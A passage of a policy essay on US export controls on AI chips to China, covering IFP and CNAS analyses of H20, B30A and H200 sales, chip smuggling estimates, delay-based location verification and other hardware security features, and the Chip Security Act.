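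However, IFP had correctly identified the government's legal reasoning. Nvidia said officials were worried that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or connection bandwidth, which is close to what IFP wanted BIS to put in a general rule.

IFP had argued that blocking the sales would cost Nvidia little, because other customers would buy whatever it could manufacture. This was true of future production but not of chips and parts that Nvidia had already bought or committed to buy. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the same quarter.

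The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and in August Trump agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. By then Chinese regulators were telling companies to stop buying it.

### The B30A and the American lead in compute

In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, with 30% to 50% less performance. Press reports described such a chip, the B30A, as half of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, with one processor instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight, at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated the B30A's TPP at about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's.

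IFP argued that halving a chip's performance achieves little if the price also halves, since a buyer can connect twice as many chips. A B30A cluster with the same performance as a B300 cluster would need twice the networking equipment, about 1.1 times the spending on servers and 0.8 times the energy. Given each item's share of the total cost, the B30A cluster would be about 24% more expensive, a difference the Chinese government could easily subsidise.

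The report's main estimate compares how much of the compute made in 2026 the United States and China would each get. IFP measured chips in B300 equivalents. It expected American companies to produce 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000, and assumed that the United States would keep three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China. If none were sold to China, the United States would get about 31 times as much compute as China (6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000).

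The other scenarios vary how many chips China buys or smuggles, and whether manufacturers can make extra chips for China (elastic supply) or have to take them from other customers (inelastic supply).

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China, in B300 equivalents | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, 4% smuggled | 0.28 million | 11.7x | 11.2x |
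| Conservative: 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.1 million | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Baseline: 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.0 million | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Aggressive: 45% of all American planned output | 3.1 million | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

The 31-fold lead depends heavily on the estimate of Chinese production. If China made twice as many chips as IFP expected, the lead would fall to about 15-fold. With exports, in the baseline case with elastic supply, the same change would lower the lead only from 2.4-fold to 2.3-fold. IFP's conclusion that large sales would remove most of the advantage is therefore more robust than the 31-fold figure. These figures cover one year's production, whereas IFP put the American lead in AI supercomputers already running in 2025 at about five to one.

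The aggressive scenario is the least plausible. It requires companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their own chips instead of selling them, to start supplying China on a large scale.

Trump refused to sell Blackwell chips to China after meeting its president, Xi Jinping, in the autumn of 2025. He said the United States would not let anybody else have the most advanced chips.

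### The H200

The administration then considered allowing exports to China of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. The H200 went on sale in 2024 and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 6.7 times as many as the H20. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argued that the chip was still far from obsolete. Eighteen of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Hoppers, and developers had typically used each generation to train leading models for about four years.

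Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP reduced this to 1.7 by dividing it by three factors:

- 2, because Nvidia compared 4-bit calculations (FP4) on Blackwell with 8-bit ones (FP8) on the H200, although few companies had found a way to exploit 4-bit speed;
- 3.5, because Nvidia tested the H200 with poor connections between chips;
- 2.5, because the H200 is cheaper.

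The factor for connections is the most doubtful because it relies on networking equipment that Nvidia no longer appeared to sell for such large groups of H200s. Industry experts told IFP that without this equipment, an H200 would deliver 2.5 to 5 times less per dollar on typical large models. For training, IFP estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

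IFP reran its scenarios with the H200. It assumed that China would spend the same amount as before but get 70% as much compute, with up to $15 billion in subsidies, and would keep smuggling some Blackwells. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much of 2026's new compute as China, or 49 times as much if companies made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to 4.0 times at the lower end of Chinese demand and about 1.3 times at the upper end (1.2 in IFP's summary). With full use of 4-bit calculation, the lead would be 6.7 times at the lower end and 2.1 times at the upper end. H200 sales would therefore reduce the American lead somewhat less than B30A sales, but the difference would be small if companies kept calculating in 8 bits.

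On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, under which it reviews applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and a similar AMD chip. A company's shipments of a product to China, measured by TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The company must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

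### Do the sales take chips from American buyers?

BIS did not explain how officials should check these promises. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, published in March 2026, offered a method. IFP estimated that the volume limit would allow Nvidia and AMD to export between 817,000 and one million chips, almost all of them H200s. These chips would provide about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year.

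The study distinguishes chips in stock from new production. Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s in stock. New orders had collapsed, with combined sales of the H100 and H200 falling from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted the stock at current prices. Some might have paid the $27,000 offered to Chinese buyers, since online prices were $30,000 to $34,000, but large customers negotiate their own discounts. IFP listed questions that BIS could ask to find out.

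The evidence was much stronger for new production. Every H200 needs processor wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, and manufacturers had sold out of all three. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of the same memory, so making 100,000 H200s could displace 75,000 B200s. Because a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all.

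If nobody in America wants the stock, Nvidia can export most of it without breaching the supply condition or the volume limit. The certification therefore does little to restrict the sales that Nvidia could make fastest, and IFP's objection to those sales has to rest on what China gains from them.

### Beijing held back the H200

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but few arrived. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that each buyer's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten buyers, so the allowances could total one million chips, which was IFP's upper estimate.

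Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. In November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. The Reuters figure is hard to interpret because that many chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia reported.

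Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the controls help Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Developers write software for the chips they have, so as long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they improve Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei is expensive. If Washington cuts them off, the best engineers in China have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei earns the revenue it needs to design better chips and eventually sell them around the world. Nvidia loses a market that its chief executive at the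 time, Jensen Huang, valued at $50 billion a year, and with it money for research. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Selling chips that are a generation old might keep China dependent while the United States stays ahead.

IFP partly accepts this argument, which relies on path dependence, the idea behind IFP's own programme. In a note to the H200 report, IFP says it is plausible that a complete ban would push Huawei's chips towards expert users such as DeepSeek, who would improve the software faster than government offices would. But it adds that the Chinese government has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, which caused a training run to fail, so the process has started regardless of US policy.

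IFP's main reply was that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make, not by demand. Five estimates of its 2025 output ranged from the equivalent of 40,000 to 146,000 B300s, or 1% to 4% of American production. Estimates for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected output to fall from 146,000 to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. Reports suggested that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips came out of the factory usable. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained a TSMC processor and Korean memory, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened. IFP argued that as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, American chips add to China's compute without replacing Huawei's.

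That reply holds only while the shortage lasts, as IFP acknowledges. IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China the immersion lithography machines it can still buy, which print the circuits on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, so the plan depends on the Dutch government. If China learns to produce chips in quantity anyway, it will have both the factories and the software its developers have improved.

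Events in 2026 count against both IFP and advocates of keeping China dependent on American chips. IFP had expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be "short-lived or reduced in scope", because Chinese companies needed the compute too badly. Beijing instead held back the H200 for most of the year, so sales fell far below even the conservative scenario. But Beijing also protected Huawei's market even when Washington was willing to sell, as IFP had predicted, and the dependence strategy can achieve little if China doesn't buy the chips.

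### Congress and the GAIN AI Act

Many members of Congress wanted stricter limits than the administration did. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the act addressed a nonexistent problem. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill that December. The BIS rule issued a month later still required companies to certify that American buyers would not lose out, and IFP attributed this condition to the efforts in Congress.

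IFP wrote its March 2026 study partly to inform another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump's refusal to sell the B30A would become law for that period, but BIS could still license the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act and two other export control bills to the next defence bill.

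## Security features built into AI chips

BIS can refuse a licence before a sale, but once a chip is abroad, the agency has no reliable way to tell where it is or who is using it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, but anyone can set up a new company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and BIS may need years to investigate it and add it to the list.

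Fist and his colleagues wanted AI chips to have features that provide evidence of their location or make them less useful to someone who breaks the rules. CNAS published much of this work, and IFP's proposals built on it.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Nobody had counted the chips, so they built a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases and accounts for the possibility that some reports are false.

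Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among sellers who gave figures, server listings averaged about 1,200 processors and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

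Grunewald and Fist call the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and some of the stock may have arrived before 2024. Yet they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips that year, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. They estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, so smuggling could have been anything from a minor leak to a serious failure of the controls.

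BIS had little capacity to narrow the range, with six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Nvidia did not acknowledge the problem until 3 December 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not said so before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

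The paper recommended that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner, that intelligence agencies share leads with BIS, and that Congress raise the agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Like IFP's March submission, it backed rewards for whistleblowers, which senators had since proposed in a bill. The Senate passed that bill unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The paper also recommended that chip designers add software to verify location, which would help BIS catch smugglers and produce much better data on how many chips they move.

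### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, had already examined such features in detail. In December 2024 Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri summarised that analysis in a working paper and added recommendations for policymakers. They used the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a secure component in a chip or related hardware that helps verify or enforce rules on its use. Such mechanisms are common in consumer products. An iPhone uses one to block unauthorised apps, and many video games use one to stop cheating.

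The security features were meant to narrow export controls as well as improve enforcement. BIS cannot tell what happens to a chip after export, so it restricts harmless buyers along with dangerous ones. It also has to keep widening its controls because, as AI methods improve, developers need fewer and weaker chips to build a model with a given dangerous ability. CNAS argued that chips with suitable security features would let BIS restrict fewer customers. BIS had shown interest in this in October 2023, when it asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large, dangerous models and might qualify for an exemption.

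The working paper recommended federal research funding, technical standards from NIST, and export rules that reward companies for adding security features. It also warned that companies do not usually design commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a smuggler's customer in China might be such an attacker.

### How to locate a chip by timing its reply

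Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to make sure the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.
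4. Half the time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance between chip and server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. (Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so the limit would be 1,500 km if somebody built a radio link for the whole route.)

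The usefulness of timing a chip's replies to check its location depends on where the servers are. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule China out, which many ordinary networks could not manage.

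A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence of its location, because the chip could be in China or on a congested network in Malaysia. The method also checks only where chips are, not who uses them, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data centre.

Smugglers could take a chip offline. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga accepts that this is fairly easy but argues that it would still alert BIS, which could then investigate only the offline chips. Some legitimate chips would also be offline, since chips break down and some owners keep their systems off the internet for security. How well the method works would therefore depend on how many legitimate chips go offline and how many officers BIS has to investigate them.

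Faking a location is much harder. Relaying the signal through another country only adds delay, so a smuggler would have to extract the secret key from each chip and put it in a device outside China that could respond in the chip's place. Burga thinks only state-backed attackers might be able to do this for thousands of chips, and that it would take a lot of time and money.

### Features that limit a chip's use

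Location verification would tell BIS that somebody had probably moved a chip, but the chip would still work. Other mechanisms would make a smuggled chip less useful:

- **Offline licensing:** The chip needs a digital licence that allows a set amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. Some companies already sell licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely.
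- **Metering:** The chip records how much work it does, which could reveal a large training run without exposing the data or the model. Offline licensing depends on it.
- **Bandwidth limits:** The chip can exchange data at high speed with only a certain number of others. Its owner can use it for smaller jobs but cannot connect thousands of chips to train an advanced model.

Burga considered location verification ready to use because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. He thought some of the other mechanisms might need years of research to secure. His draft rule nevertheless set a date only ten months away for BIS to start certifying chips that limit their own use, compared with 60 days for location verification. The bandwidth limits may also become less useful as developers rely more on inference, which small groups of chips can handle.

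### Burga's conditional export control

In May 2025 Burga proposed a way to get companies to build these features without requiring them to. The proposal was based on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. The rule put countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on eighteen allies, full restrictions on China and other countries under arms embargoes, and most of the world in between. A licence exception let each company in the middle tier import chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s worth $42.5 million.

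Burga thought this exception was the weakest part of the system, because smugglers could set up many shell companies and use the allowance for each. He wanted BIS to lower the limit to 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s, in less trusted countries and those it suspected of supplying smugglers. These included Malaysia, Singapore and India. Companies there could still import up to 26.9 million if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate. Nvidia and its competitors would then have a commercial reason to develop secure chips, and would have to pay for tests showing that the security features worked.

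The lower limit would have made smuggling more complicated but not much more expensive. The smuggler in Malaysia would have needed 12 shell companies instead of two to import 2,400 chips. Each company would have cost a few thousand dollars, and the order may have been worth $120 million. Moving 140,000 chips in a year would have taken 700 companies instead of 83. BIS would have had a better chance of noticing 700 companies, if it had enough staff to look for them.

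Burga cited as a precedent a 2016 rule that let companies send sensitive technical data abroad without the usual export restrictions if they encrypted it to a high standard. The State Department later added a similar exemption to its rules for military technology, and all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard. Good encryption already existed in 2016, but BIS would have had to write requirements for chip features that nobody had yet built, a difficulty Burga acknowledged. He suggested that BIS set security goals and judge each design separately.

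Fist opposed requiring every security feature on every exported chip, because companies might have to install mechanisms that didn't work properly, slowed the chips down or cost too much. But he thought the government could reasonably require well-understood features, such as delay-based location verification. He would not have allowed certified chips into China or Russia, because their governments had the resources to defeat the protections.

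Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. This removed both the exception Burga wanted to amend and his most recent precedent, a programme in the same rule that gave trusted data centre operators larger allowances if they could verify that their chips had not moved. Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore again had no general licence requirement, so BIS would have had to impose a new restriction before it could offer to relax it.

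The basic idea could still work where licences remained. A month later, Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of ordinary export licences. IFP had also called for chip tracking in its April report on the H20.

### A separate processor to check the chip

IFP published a more ambitious design in August 2025 as part of *The Launch Sequence*. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposed adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. This processor would sit in the path of the data going in and out of the main chip, so it could check what the chip was doing without relying on the security of the rest of the computer. A sealed enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. If it detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys and disable the chip.

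Besides verifying location, the system could, for example, let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test, or how much compute its training had used, without handing over the model. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers no longer had to take the seller's word for the mileage. Cryptographic methods can in theory prove such claims with software alone, but they still require far too much computation to be practical for AI.

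The essay asks for about $30 million over three years to build a prototype and develop it far enough for industry to take over. It argues that chip companies will not do this on their own soon enough for the data centres being built over the next few years. The proposed schedule would probably miss much of that construction too, because a programme started in late 2025 would hand its work to industry in 2028, and chipmakers would still have to fit it into their products.

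### The Chip Security Act

The White House took up the simplest of these ideas, location verification, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It told agencies to explore with industry the use of location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not require chipmakers to do anything.

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, had already introduced versions of the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification, with stronger security features to follow later. Exporters would also have had to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

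The bill became more flexible as it moved through the House. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed on-site audits and certifications by American companies as alternatives to pings, the timed signals used in delay-based verification. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with similar options by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. That version gave Commerce a year to require a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server company, with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

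Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner may have time to prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports this criticism, since the smuggler fooled inspectors by installing the chips and moving them afterwards. Commerce would choose which mechanism to require, so the law could lead to worldwide location checks or to little more than paperwork.

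There is little evidence that IFP helped shape the bill. Fist and Burga had promoted location verification before the bill was introduced, but Huizenga credited technical help from the administration and feedback from industry, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. The bill also differs from Burga's proposal by requiring security features without offering companies looser limits in return.

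Support grew in November 2026 after reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and suspect the executive of spying for Beijing, which denies it, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Chip Security Act is one of the three bills that Senator Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill. His approval was the last that lawmakers needed, Faisal reports. Congress was expected to release the text within days but still had to pass the defence bill.

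### Backdoors and privacy

Nvidia objected that such features could make its chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that backdoors and kill switches would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device the National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data. CNAS had used the same chip as an example of what to avoid.

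The objection is strongest against mechanisms that can disable a chip. An attacker who stole the keys to an offline licensing system might be able to shut down data centres, and one who triggered the tamper detection might destroy the chips in them. Location verification needs much less access, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. It still requires software that accepts messages from outside, which attackers could target. Ammann and Dalrymple want developers to publish their designs so that independent experts can look for backdoors.

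Delay-based verification locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles and transmits nothing about the work it is doing. Burga therefore calls it fully privacy-preserving, which is a little too strong, because regular checks would also reveal when each chip was online, and BIS would need to know who owned the chip to act on the result. Cloud companies already hold far more sensitive information about their customers, but a foreign government might not want an American agency to have even this much.

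Beijing's reaction showed that suspicion of a backdoor could hurt sales whether or not one existed. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A year later, when senators moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

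### What Nvidia has built

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

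Nvidia had already released a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The product lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the product could prevent smuggling, and smugglers have no reason to use it voluntarily.

Nvidia plans to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). The change came as documents revealed that Nvidia's contracts with Megaspeed were worth $13.3 billion, about 70 times BIS's 2025 budget.
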